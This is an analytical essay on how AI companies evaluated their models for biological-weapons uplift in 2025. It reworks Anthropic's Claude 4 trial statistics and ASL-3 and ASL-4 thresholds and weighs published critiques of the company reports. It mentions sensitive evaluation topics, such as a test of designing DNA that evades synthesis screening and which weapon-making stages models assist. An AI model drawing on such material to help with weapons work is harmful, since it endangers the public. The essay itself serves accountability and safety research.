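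The decision was less voluntary than the word "precautionary" suggests. Anthropic described its policy as allowing it to protect a model more strongly than it is sure the model needs. But the policy allows ASL-2 only for models that are sufficiently far below the threshold. Anthropic could have delayed Opus 4 and tested it further, but it could not have released the model under ASL-2 while it was unsure whether the model was far enough below.

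The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers that block a narrow range of harmful information. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), these classifiers at first covered only biological weapons, although the threshold includes others. The ASL-3 standard also requires stronger security against theft of the model.

### The planning trial

Anthropic repeated the planning trial it had run for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this time with groups of 8 to 10 people from the contractors Sepal AI and Mercor. One group had only the internet, and the others also had Opus 4 or Sonnet 4 without safeguards.

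| Group | Average score | Uplift ratio | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% (± 13) | | |
| Sonnet 4, earlier snapshot | 42% (± 11) | 1.70 | 1.1 to 2.5 |
| Opus 4 | 63% (± 13) | 2.53 | 1.7 to 3.6 |

Anthropic did not publish the ranges in the last column. They rest on two assumptions, that the ± figures are standard deviations and that each group had nine people. The relative error of a ratio then combines the relative errors of the two averages. For Opus 4 it is

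$$\sqrt{\left(\frac{13}{25\sqrt{9}}\right)^2+\left(\frac{13}{63\sqrt{9}}\right)^2}\approx 0.19,$$

and the 95% range runs from the measured ratio divided by about 1.44 to the ratio multiplied by about 1.44. If the ± figures are standard errors instead, the ranges are so wide that the trial shows very little about either model.

Most of this uncertainty comes from the control group, because an error of a few points matters more when the average is 25% than when it is 63%. Anthropic could have narrowed the ranges most by recruiting more people to work with the internet alone. But even with 36 people in the control group, the range for Opus 4 would have been about 2.0 to 3.1.

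Both ratios were below 2.8, the highest level at which Anthropic considered the risk acceptable. Opus 4 would have reached 2.8 if its group had averaged 70% instead of 63%. Anthropic nevertheless judged the result "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3". The statistics support this judgment. On the same assumptions, and ignoring all other evidence, Opus 4's true ratio has a nearly 30% chance of being above 2.8, compared with about 1% for Sonnet 4.

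The Sonnet 4 figure may understate the released model's effect, because participants used an earlier snapshot that Anthropic thought was probably less capable. The released version would have had to raise the group's average by another 21 points to match Opus 4, and by 28 to reach the 2.8 bar. An improvement that large late in training would be surprising, but Anthropic published no comparison of snapshots from which to estimate it. Anthropic described the results as initial and planned further testing, which it did not expect to change the verdict.

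The spread of scores also differed from February's. Among external participants using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, someone one standard deviation below the average scored about 29%, less than a fairly good participant in the control group. With Opus 4, a participant at the same point scored about 50%, more than the 38% scored by someone one standard deviation above the control group's average. Opus 4 seems to have helped nearly everyone who used it, which matters for a threshold based on how many people could do harm. However, Deloitte updated its marking scheme between the two trials, so part of the difference may come from the grading.

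At the other end of Anthropic's scale, a ratio of 5 or a "raw uplift" of 0.8 would have meant significant additional risk. The ratio was again out of reach, because the control group's average limited it to 4. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, published by Epoch AI, noticed the same problem and tried to work out what raw uplift means. They suggested that it could be the difference between the two averages divided by the average of the group with the model. If $c$ is the control group's average and $m$ is the average with the model, this gives

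$$\frac{m-c}{m}=1-\frac{c}{m},$$

which is exactly 0.8 when the ratio $m/c$ is 5. Ho and Berg thought this a less natural definition than a simple difference, but it would explain why Anthropic gave the two figures together. They would be the same bar, and equally impossible to reach in this trial.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes another planning trial, designed to test Anthropic's safeguards, with 24 people who had backgrounds in science or engineering but no biology experience. They were split into three groups of eight. Those who had a model without safeguards for up to 16 hours wrote significantly better plans than those who had only the internet. Anthropic did not name the model, give the scores, or explain whether any participants were also in the system card's trial. But these participants fit the ASL-3 threshold's description, and the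 system card is much less specific about its participants' backgrounds.

In the same report, Anthropic says it expects a non-expert to need dozens of queries over weeks or months to make a weapon. Neither trial gave people that much time with a model. This is a bigger problem for the Sonnet 4 verdict than for the Opus 4 verdict, because Anthropic relied on a low ratio to release Sonnet 4 without the stronger safeguards.

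### What changed since February

Three months earlier, Anthropic had judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a ratio of about 2.1, was "sufficiently far away" from the threshold. Anthropic had not changed the 2.8 bar, and Opus 4 was still below it.

The simplest explanation is that Opus 4 scored too close to the threshold ratio of 2.8 for Anthropic to rule ASL-3 out. The groups with Claude 3.7 Sonnet had fallen 17 and 19 points short of the average needed to reach that ratio, while the group with Opus 4 fell seven points short. On Deloitte's updated marking scheme, which allows a fairer comparison, the ratio rose from 1.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 2.53 for Opus 4. Anthropic therefore ruled ASL-3 out for Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 55% of the threshold and for Sonnet 4 at 61%, but not for Opus 4 at 90%. It has not explained how large the margin must be, so readers can't tell how it would judge a model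 with a ratio of 2.2.

In February, Deloitte's red-teaming suggested to Anthropic that its models did not have "capabilities warranting ASL-3 protections", but in May, Deloitte's experts found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process of acquiring a weapon. Several outside testers reported that it "performed qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested. Anthropic added that Opus 4 still did poorly in other important parts of the process.

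One of the automated tests gave stronger evidence for ASL-3 than either the trial or the experts did. On the long-form virology tasks, a score above 0.80 is supposed to rule ASL-3 in. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one task and 0.72 on the other. Anthropic wrote only that these results increased its "level of concern", and it still concluded that it had not determined whether the model was over the threshold. The 0.83 is not necessarily decisive, since the margin is small, the other task fell short, and both scores reflect the best of several attempts. But by Anthropic's own rule, this result was evidence that the model had the ability, not just a failure to show that it lacked it. If Anthropic did not intend one score above 0.80 to rule ASL-3 in, it should have set a rule for combining the two.

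Critical failures counted for less than before because everyone in the new trial had them too. Anthropic also described the red-teamers' findings more cautiously. In February, it wrote that the model's errors "would have prevented real-world success", but in May it wrote that they would have done so "for many actors", which leaves open the possibility that some would succeed.

The policy's wording is another reason not to rely on critical failures. The activation report quotes the threshold as the ability to significantly assist people in "obtaining, producing, or deploying" such weapons, while the system card describes it as help to "create/obtain and deploy" them. Under the "or" wording, a model could cross the threshold by helping greatly with one stage even if its user would fail at another, whereas under the "and" wording an error at any stage is evidence that the model is below the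 threshold. The red-teamers found that Opus 4 added substantial risk in some parts of the process but made fatal errors in others, which is much more worrying under the "or" wording.

Anthropic had also decided on the safeguards before it finished assessing the model. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it resolved to apply stronger protections to its "next, most advanced model", even if it had not yet established that they were necessary. Anthropic said it wanted the protections to be ready before a model needed them and expected to have to improve them through use. It also observed that testing takes longer as models get closer to a threshold, so a firm answer could take a long time.

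This was a sensible plan, but it makes the ASL-3 release harder to interpret as a test result. Anthropic would have released Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards even if its scores had been somewhat lower. According to the card, Anthropic focused its testing on ruling out ASL-4 for both models and ASL-3 for Sonnet 4. It had less need to determine whether Opus 4 required ASL-3, because those safeguards were already in place.

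Stronger safeguards were also ready by May, whereas in February Anthropic would have had to hold back a finished model until it had built them. The published evidence doesn't show whether Anthropic would have called a ratio of 2.53 "sufficiently close" if that verdict had meant a long delay. Ho and Berg considered the precaution largely justified, since they too thought that the existing tests could not rule out ASL-3.

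### The tests behind Sonnet 4's verdict

The verdict on Sonnet 4 needed stronger evidence than the one on Opus 4, because Anthropic claimed to know that Sonnet 4 was below the threshold. The table compares the new models' results with the bars set in the February and May cards.

| Test | Bar in February | Bar in May | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Ratio up to 2.8 acceptable; ratio of 5 or average of 80% a sign of ASL-3 | Ratio up to 2.8 acceptable; ratio of 5 or raw uplift of 0.8 a significant risk | 2.53 | 1.70 |
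| Long-form virology tasks | One task; below 50% rules ASL-3 out, above 80% rules it in | Two tasks, same lines | 0.83 and 0.72 | 0.55 and 0.635 |
| VCT | Expert level in every subfield | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Knowledge questions | 27 of 33 | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| LAB-Bench subset | Human level on all four tasks, but no longer valid for ruling out | Human level on all four tasks | Human level or better on three | Approaching human level |
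| DNA screening | Not reported | A workable design that evades several screening methods | Not reached | Not reached |
| Expert red-teaming | No fixed bar | No fixed bar | Substantially more risk in some parts | Similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet |

Sonnet 4 met the bar on the VCT, as did all the other models Anthropic reported, so the test does not support the claim that Sonnet 4 is below ASL-3. The new bar is much easier to reach than February's. The change was cautious, but in practice it removed the VCT from the decision.

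Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was probably mistaken to call the VCT saturated. The best published score at the time was o3's 43.8%, and they found it implausible that faulty questions could account for the rest. The disagreement is partly about what "saturated" means. Even a test that can no longer rule anything out can show which models are improving. On the VCT, Sonnet 4 scored slightly lower than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Opus 4 slightly higher. This is modest evidence that Sonnet 4 was no better at virology than a model Anthropic had already released, and Anthropic could have given it more weight. A higher threshold, such as matching experts in every subfield, would also have kept the test useful for longer, but Anthropic did not report scores by subfield.

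The long-form tasks, each on a different biological agent, were inconclusive. Sonnet 4's scores of 0.55 and 0.635 fall between the rule-out and rule-in thresholds. Anthropic correctly summarized the result as "remains below our rule-in threshold", but a developer needs a score below the rule-out threshold to release a model under ASL-2.

These scores are also hard to compare with earlier ones. In February, Anthropic reported 69.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In May, it reported that Sonnet 4 did slightly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the long-form tasks, even though both of Sonnet 4's scores are below 69.7%. Anthropic must have changed the tasks or the scoring, but it kept the 50% and 80% thresholds.

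The two tasks are also scored on different scales. Anthropic labels one score "max of 5" and the other "pass@5" without defining either. Pass@5 usually means the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds. If every part of the task is equally hard and the attempts are independent, Sonnet 4's 0.635 corresponds to a success rate of about 18% per attempt, and Opus 4's 0.72 to about 22%. The two models were therefore close on the pass@5 task, but Opus 4 was far ahead on the other. Most of the improvement over Claude 3.7 Sonnet came from the design part of the tasks, not from the laboratory protocols.

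Both models scored 17 out of 33 on the knowledge questions, so that score cannot explain why Anthropic judged only Sonnet 4 to be below the ASL-3 threshold. Anthropic described the score as "well below the threshold of concern", but that threshold was 27, and a model exactly as good as the experts would also fall well short of it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had each scored 18, so four models of quite different ability scored within one point of each other. Either Anthropic's models had stopped improving at this kind of question or the test cannot detect the improvement.

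Anthropic used LAB-Bench again in May with the same bar, although it had dismissed the benchmark as saturated in February. Opus 4 matched or beat the human score on three tasks but was far below it on interpreting scientific figures. Sonnet 4 beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same three tasks and was approaching the human score. Neither model reached the bar, though Opus 4 missed it only because of the figures task. If LAB-Bench was too easy a test to rule out ASL-3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it was certainly too easy for a model that mostly scored higher.

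The card also includes a SecureBio test of whether a model's designs would work and also get past the screening that companies use to stop dangerous orders of synthetic DNA. All the models managed one or the other, but none managed both in a single design. Among the automated tests, this is the only failure to meet a stated bar that is not obviously the result of a badly placed bar. But Opus 4 fell short in the same way, so the result does not distinguish the two models, and it concerns only one obstacle among many.

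The remaining evidence is the planning trial and the red-teaming. The trial is fairly good evidence that Sonnet 4 was below the 2.8 bar, if the standard deviations are what they appear to be and the released model was not much better than the snapshot. The 21-point gap between the Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 groups is also unlikely to be chance, with a 95% range of roughly 10 to 32 points. The trial therefore supports treating the two models differently. Its main weakness, as with the February trial, is that nobody knows how marks for a written plan relate to success in a laboratory.

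Deloitte's red-teamers found that Sonnet 4 was similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and clearly below Opus 4. They noted some improvement in parts of the process, but not enough to increase the harm. Their opinion gives little support to the ASL-2 release unless the February verdict on Claude 3.7 Sonnet was right. Most of the case for Sonnet 4 similarly rests on it doing about as well as a model already on sale and much worse than Opus 4, the model Anthropic was worried about.

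Comparing each model with the previous one has the problem that the fixed 2023 baseline is meant to avoid. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) on most tests, and Sonnet 4 was close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Of the tests on which Sonnet 4 did better, only the planning trial compared people with and without access to a model.

Anthropic's documents differ on how far below the threshold Sonnet 4 was. Anthropic wrote in the system card that the model's improvements "remained below the ASL-3 thresholds of concern", but in the activation report that they "did not approach" those thresholds. The policy requires a model to be sufficiently far below, so only the stronger claim would justify the release. The published results support the weaker claim reasonably well, but the stronger one is difficult to reconcile with a model that met the VCT bar and could not be ruled out by the long-form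 tasks.

### The ASL-4 verdict

Anthropic also had to show that Opus 4 was below ASL-4, because its policy requires this for any model it releases under ASL-3. The ASL-4 threshold concerns models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes, for example to design new weapons or greatly speed up existing work. Anthropic called its analysis of these threats preliminary but wrote that it could "confidently rule out" ASL-4 capabilities, based on three sources of evidence.

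SecureBio's creative biology questions test the unusual knowledge someone would need to engineer harmless organisms in new ways. Opus 4 averaged 0.45, Sonnet 4 averaged 0.37 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 0.41, differences small enough to be chance. Nobody had yet measured how human experts score, but SecureBio's researchers expected about 10%, so all three models may already have scored far above experts. The test also had no firm threshold, and Anthropic counted a score similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's as weak evidence against ASL-4. It warned that judging each model against the last could have a "frog-boiling effect", in which gradual changes hide the crossing of a threshold, so it did not treat the test as a strong rule-out.

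The choice of scoring made a large difference. When Anthropic took the best of 30 answers to each question, Opus 4's score rose to 0.81 and Sonnet 4's to 0.74. Anthropic preferred the average because an attacker could not tell which of the 30 answers was right. That argument is fair for a novice but less convincing for the state programmes in the ASL-4 threshold, which employ scientists and can test several ideas in laboratories. On the long-form virology tasks, by contrast, Anthropic reported the best of five attempts, even though the ASL-3 threshold is about people who would find it much harder than state programmes to recognise the right one.

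The second source was a set of six computational tasks, developed by Anthropic with Faculty.ai, that had models use specialist software to analyse and design biological sequences. On four tasks, all models scored clearly below the threshold below which Anthropic would rule out the ability. Half of the outputs from Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were above the threshold on one of the other two tasks, and a substantial number were above it on the other. Anthropic found that models could get very high scores on some tasks by looking up or remembering published results, and it discounted these scores because the threat it had in mind involves new research. The four low scores are good evidence of a weakness, since state scientists would need reliable help with this sort of work. The two higher ones remained unresolved until Anthropic could remove the leaked answers.

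Finally, one expert in bioengineering and biosecurity questioned several helpful-only snapshots over two days. The expert found that Opus 4 gave some uplift in at least one place but was about as capable as a helpful-only version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and concluded that it was unlikely to help experts to a "substantially concerning degree". This was the most direct evidence on whether the model could help specialists design something new, and it agrees with the computational results. But a single expert may miss abilities outside the fields they know best that a state programme with many specialists would find.

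## The critics' case of June 2025 and how far it holds

By June 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published biology results for their latest models, and outsiders began to compare those results with the companies' risk verdicts. On 9 June, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a website that scores AI companies on safety, published *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025). It argued that many of the results look strong and that the companies usually don't explain why those results indicate safety. Epoch AI published Ho and Berg's analysis four days later.

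### What Stein-Perlman argued

Stein-Perlman mainly argues that developers failed to show their models were safe, which is different from claiming that the models were dangerous. He illustrates the difference with hacking tests. Meta concluded from low scores that its model was not dangerous, but other researchers got much better results from the same model, raising its score on one set of tests from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman accepts that the model had no dangerous hacking ability but still calls Meta's reasoning "totally wrong".

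He goes a little further about o3, writing that its results "seem to suggest" dangerous biological capabilities, but he insists only that they don't rule such capabilities out. In August, in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Stein-Perlman (2025) wrote only that the companies "certainly didn't show" that this generation of models lacked these capabilities. He thought almost all the risk came from more powerful future models.

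How much the narrower claim matters depends on what each company's framework requires it to prove. Under Anthropic's rule, Sonnet 4 would require ASL-3 if the company failed to show that the model was "sufficiently far away" from the threshold. OpenAI's framework has no such rule, so a poorly supported verdict on o3 did not necessarily violate it.

The critics say OpenAI doesn't explain how it got from its scores to "on the cusp", or what result would change its conclusion. Google DeepMind wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not "consistently or completely" get users through the key bottlenecks, but it shared results from only six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic gave thresholds for many tests but mostly did not explain what they meant or which tests the verdict depended on. It also repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, which doesn't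 show that Sonnet 4 was safe.

Stein-Perlman asked the companies to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds, and thought this "should be easy". In a comment under the post, he admitted that he did not expect test results to affect companies' decisions much in practice.

### His reading of the o3 card

Stein-Perlman writes that o3 does well on the long-form questions, one of the four biology tests in the o3 card, and "matches or substantially outperforms" the expert baseline on the other three. This is accurate if the baseline is a single expert. On ProtocolQA it is true only of the helpful-only o3 with browsing, but that is the right version to judge by.

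His post doesn't mention that every version of o3 scored below the consensus baselines, which pool the experts' answers, on ProtocolQA and the tacit-knowledge set. This omission makes the results look more one-sided than they were, but it barely weakens his main argument, because OpenAI never claimed that a model has to match a consensus before it can help a novice.

The suggestion that the scores point to danger is harder to defend. Of the three single-expert baselines that o3 beat, GPT-4o had already passed all but the ProtocolQA one, and OpenAI had rated GPT-4o Low.

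He did not mention one detail that would have helped his case. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* that o3 and o1 both scored 59% on OpenAI's single-choice virology questions. When SecureBio tested the two models in its harder format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI's version may have been too easy to show the improvement. SecureBio recommended the harder format only after the o3 card came out, so using single-choice questions was not an obvious mistake at the time.

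### The two "absurd" thresholds

Stein-Perlman calls two of Anthropic's thresholds absurd, the ones for the planning trial and for the 33 questions on biological weapons. He gives no reasons in the post and refers readers to another of his websites. The arithmetic supports part of his criticism of the trial threshold and nearly all of his criticism of the question threshold.

As Ho and Berg also noticed, a ratio of 5 could not be reached in the planning trial. Both verdicts depended on a lower threshold of 2.8, which could be reached. One can object that Anthropic never showed why 2.8 is the right number, but it was a usable threshold.

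The knowledge questions are a worse case, because Anthropic cited the models' scores there as reassurance, although even a model as good as the experts would almost never reach the bar of 27 out of 33 if ties are rare. Ties are the best available defence of the bar. If the model and the experts tie on a share $t$ of the questions, an equally good model matches or beats them on a share

$$\frac{1+t}{2},$$

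and this has to be about 0.8 for an even chance of reaching 27. Ties would therefore have to occur on about three questions in five.

That defence creates another problem. Anthropic's February score of 17 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet counted the questions on which the model beat the experts, so ten ties would have been enough to reach 27. If ties were common, the model may have met the bar, and if they were rare, the bar was far too high to rule anything out. A sample question might have shown which was the case, but Reed and colleagues found that Anthropic published none, and readers can't tell whether the test asks for facts or for reasoning and planning.

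One commenter on Stein-Perlman's post thought high thresholds were reasonable because test questions are short, while real projects require long memory and learning along the way. A model may therefore have to score much higher than a person on the test to be as useful in practice. This argument may justify a high threshold for concluding that a model has a dangerous capability, but it doesn't justify treating a score just below that threshold as evidence of safety.

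### How much the models held back

Stein-Perlman also accuses the companies of poor elicitation, and concludes that models' reported capabilities are "substantially—sometimes massively—weaker" than their true ones. For example, an older Claude model scored 0.51 on a set of AI research tasks when the research organisation METR tested it, but 0.21 when Anthropic did. Google DeepMind's score on its one test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated the result to allow several attempts.

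None of these examples comes from biology, though, and he calls them cherry-picked because public information doesn't allow a systematic check. The gap could be smaller on knowledge questions, where a model either can recall an obscure fact or can't, than on long tasks, where it can stop early or misuse a tool. In the closest biological example, from Anthropic's Claude 4 system card, Opus 4's score on the creative biology questions nearly doubled when Anthropic took the best of 30 answers.

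Both companies took the most obvious precaution, testing helpful-only models. But the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) found that neither company mentioned fine-tuning a model on the subject being tested, which might have brought out more ability. The charge that the tests underestimated the models' abilities is plausible for biology, but nobody has shown how large the underestimate was.

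### Epoch AI's analysis

Ho and Berg examined the biology evaluations of eight companies and asked whether these evaluations measure the risk that an amateur could make a weapon. By their count, multiple-choice and similar automatically graded tests made up around 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

The critics found the VCT by far the most informative of the common tests, because its questions are hard, concern practical virology and draw on tacit knowledge. They thought less of ProtocolQA, which puts artificial errors into published protocols. Those errors may not resemble the ones people make, and an attacker could look up the correct protocol. The questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy often seemed to them like a science quiz. Several people who created the VCT commented on a draft of the analysis, which may have helped the test's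 standing, but the critics' reasons for favoring it are sound on their own.

This ranking makes the o3 verdict harder to defend. o3 beat nearly all the specialists on the test that Ho and Berg trust most. The two tests on which it missed a baseline were ProtocolQA, which they consider artificial, and OpenAI's tacit-knowledge set, which outsiders cannot examine because it is unpublished.

The critics are nevertheless cautious about inferring from a benchmark score that a model could help an amateur build a weapon. They consider a poor score a good sign that a model adds little risk, but a good score "highly ambiguous", since benchmarks almost always leave out real-world complications and AI experts disagree about how much these matter. Models beating virologists on the VCT lends some credibility to the idea that they could help amateurs but doesn't establish it, and the critics remain sceptical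 of inferring uplift from multiple-choice questions.

Ho and Berg concluded that the existing evaluations do not give strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to make biological weapons, mainly because the evaluations show so little either way. They supported Anthropic's precaution with Opus 4 because what the evaluations do show makes the risk plausible.

The same reasoning applies to other models, although Ho and Berg did not press the point. If ten evaluations could not rule out the danger for Opus 4, it is hard to see how the four in the o3 card could for a model of similar ability. Ho and Berg did observe that nobody knew how o4-mini would do in Anthropic's planning trial, though they considered it broadly as capable as Opus 4. Outside testers could fill such gaps and have less incentive to report low risk, but they published tests infrequently and did not always name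 the models.

### What a valid verdict needs

A developer who concludes from a test that a model is below the threshold relies on four premises:

1. Every realistic route to a weapon includes a step that novices cannot get past without help they would otherwise lack.
2. A model able to get them past that step would score at least some bar $b$ on the test.
3. The model's measured score $s$ is below $b$.
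4. The amount $e$ that better prompts, tools or repeated attempts could add to the score is too small to close the gap.

Premises 1 and 2 imply that a dangerous model would satisfy $s+e\ge b$. Premises 3 and 4 imply that this model satisfies $s+e<b$, so it is not dangerous as the threshold defines it. If a premise failed, the conclusion could still be true, but the test would no longer support it.

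| Premise | OpenAI on o3 | Anthropic on Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A step that stops novices | Not argued in the summary of the biology results | Asserted, with some of the details withheld as sensitive |
| 2. A bar that a dangerous model would reach | Bars not published | Bars published for most tests, but asserted without the analysis behind them |
| 3. A score below the bar | Scores published, but with no bar to compare them with | Supported by the planning trial, but not by the VCT or the long-form virology tasks |
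| 4. Little room for improvement | Partly supported by tests of helpful-only models with browsing | Partly supported by tests without safeguards, though the trial used an earlier snapshot |

OpenAI's argument stops at the second premise, so readers can accept all its scores and still not know whether they are reassuring. Readers can follow Anthropic's argument further, which is why critics found more specific faults in it. If Sonnet 4's ratio of 1.70 is accurate, $e$ would have to be at least 1.1 for the model to reach the 2.8 threshold, and readers can judge whether that is likely.

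A developer doesn't need every test to satisfy all four premises, because one sound rule-out test is enough. But a model's passing many easy tests can't substitute for its failing a hard one. Even a good argument of this form leaves a fair amount of doubt. If each premise independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only about 66%.

The first premise also has to hold for nearly everyone the threshold covers. Under Anthropic's definition, a person with a science degree and good laboratory technique still counts as a novice, but lack of technique does not hold that person back.

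### What the reports left out

In October 2025, Reed and colleagues checked the companies' disclosures more systematically. They compared the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks that was developed in consultation with people from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. For most tests, two of the researchers separately judged whether the report met each criterion. They then resolved their disagreements and invited the companies' safety teams to object.

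Of 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report for at least one test, and another eight were met only partly. No report met the other seven, even partly. In particular, Reed and colleagues found no example questions, no full account of elicitation and no concrete statement of what evidence would have overturned the conclusions.

| Report | Test with the best reporting | Criteria at least partly met |
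|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, open-ended | 11 of 20 |
| Claude 4 | LAB-Bench subset | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | VCT questions and Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy | 5 of 19 |

Stein-Perlman's central complaint is that the reports do not say what would have changed the verdict. The STREAM comparison, which used a slower method with written criteria, confirms this. The critics are not wholly independent of each other, since Righetti, who had criticised the o1-preview tests a year earlier, co-wrote the STREAM comparison and commented on Ho and Berg's draft. But anyone can check whether a report says what would have changed its verdict.

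Reed and colleagues also showed that a missing baseline can hide expert-level performance. When they added expert scores to Google DeepMind's six results, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error of their scores on the others. They warned that the virology comparison favours the model, because the human scores come from the harder format of the test.

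The standard covers only benchmarks, so the comparison leaves out uplift trials and red-teaming. It is still a fairly complete check on the biology section for o3, which consists of tests with graded questions. It is much less complete for Claude 4, because Anthropic based most of its verdict on the planning trial and the red-teaming.

### The case for keeping the bars private

The companies have a serious reason not to publish everything. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), key evidence about malicious actors, the technical obstacles they face and AI safety assessments stays confidential to prevent misuse. A full defence of the first premise would name the step that stops most novices. An attacker could learn what to fix from a list of the critical failures in participants' plans, and which model to ask about each stage from detailed scores. On this view, outsiders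 should expect to see only part of a good safety argument, because the full argument would reveal weak points in the defences.

This is a strong reason to withhold the threat analysis but a weak reason to withhold a pass mark, since Anthropic published pass marks for most of its tests. Ho and Berg accepted that some secrecy was legitimate but doubted that it explained every omission, because the companies also left out harmless details such as the range of possible marks in the planning trial.

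Reed and colleagues suggest redacting an example question, as OpenAI did in 2024, and letting an independent party see the material withheld from the public. Under STREAM, a report that withholds a detail for security reasons still gets credit for that detail if a third party attests to it. Reed and colleagues also accept that companies may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole instead of following fixed rules, and ask only that companies indicate in advance what would point to a higher risk. That would have answered much of Stein-Perlman's complaint without revealing anything about weapons.

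### Physical barriers and the weakest step

The most substantial defence of the verdicts is that all these tests concern information, and information alone is not enough to cause harm. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a December 2024 review of the evidence, argues that access to information is one link in a chain, that no harm can happen until someone has physically tested and released something, and that nobody had yet shown how better planning raises the risk along the whole chain. Ho and Berg report similar objections from virologists: well-equipped laboratories are expensive and hard to acquire without anyone noticing. A plan also fails if a single essential step is wrong. If most novices would fail in the laboratory whatever advice they had, a model could score at expert level and still pose very little danger.

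The argument is a better reason to think the risk is small than to think the uplift is small. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of producing a workable plan from 10% to 40%, and that one in a hundred people with a workable plan could carry it out. The model then raises the novice's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 4 in 1,000. The physical barrier makes both figures a hundred times smaller, but the uplift ratio is still 4, well above the 2.8 that Anthropic considers acceptable under real-world conditions.

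The physical stage therefore supports a verdict about uplift only if it is practically impossible for novices, or if most of the people who could manage it could have planned without the model. The second condition is quite realistic, since laboratory skill and biological knowledge tend to go together. Alternatively, a company could say that "significantly" refers to the absolute increase in risk, but it would then need to estimate how many people might try.

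The argument from the weakest step also gives little warning. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk* (2025) reported that people using Claude 4 models wrote plans with "substantially fewer critical failures" than people with only the internet. Because one fatal error is enough to make a plan fail, a verdict based on failure would not change until a model removed the last such error.

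Materials may be a weaker barrier than they used to be. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, responds to the objection about equipment by arguing that automation and outsourcing could remove such bottlenecks and that some kinds of knowledge help people get past them. Anthropic similarly wrote in September that cheaper and more standardised laboratory supplies have made materials less of a bottleneck. A company that believes this can't rely heavily on the difficulty of getting materials to argue that its models are below the threshold.

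### Is tacit knowledge a real barrier?

The strongest attack on the first premise came from Brent and McKelvey (2025), two researchers writing for RAND, an American policy research organisation. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, they argue that safety assessments are based on the false assumption that making a biological weapon takes tacit knowledge. They posted a first version three days after Stein-Perlman's critique, and RAND published the final one in December.

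Brent and McKelvey's main case study is the Norwegian ultranationalist Anders Breivik, who had no scientific training and made a bomb in 2011 with the help of information from the internet. According to a careful account of their argument in *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a blog post by a writer at the University of Virginia, Breivik's notes show that written instructions were not enough for him. He also had to choose between alternatives, work around practical limits and troubleshoot repeatedly. Brent and McKelvey infer that persistence can replace formal expertise, and assert that his work was more complex than the laboratory manipulations used with animal viruses.

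Brent and McKelvey derive "elements of success" from such cases, meaning the parts of a technical project that a person or model can describe in words. They then held long dialogues about a virology procedure with Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), and concluded that all three gave accurate guidance. They therefore accept that even GPT-4o was already dangerous, a conclusion that most people in this debate would treat as a reason to distrust the tests.

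The critics' conclusion goes further than their evidence supports. They chose Breivik, a single case, because he succeeded, and people who tried something similar and gave up leave fewer records. His project was chemistry, and many virologists might dispute the critics' judgement that virology is easier. The dialogues show that models can produce guidance that two knowledgeable readers consider accurate, but not that a novice could follow it.

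Part of the dispute is about the definition of tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* uses the paper's definition, which is know-how that people can't easily articulate. Know-how stops being tacit in this sense once a model puts it into words, so it is easy to show that models can supply much of what scientists used to call tacit. That doesn't apply to what Ho and Berg call somatic tacit knowledge, the physical skill that comes from practice. Although they think sceptics somewhat overstate its importance, because expert virologists don't seem to rank it above other bottlenecks, they agree that written tests can't measure it.

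If Brent and McKelvey are right, the companies lose their best reason for thinking that novices would fail, but the models' uplift could still be small. Breivik learned what he needed a decade before ChatGPT, using the kind of resources that OpenAI and Anthropic count as the baseline. Anthropic saw a hint of the same thing in a 2024 laboratory pilot. All eight participants did surprisingly well at basic tasks, and those with Claude did no better than those with only the internet.

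## Verdicts from July 2025 to late 2026: precautionary classifications and the next thresholds

While critics disputed the verdict on o3, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said he expected some of o3's successors to reach the High threshold (Axios, *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, June 2025). He worried that novices would reproduce threats experts already understand, and he did not think models could yet help create unknown ones. He added that the safeguards would have to be close to perfect and that a 99% success rate would not be good enough.

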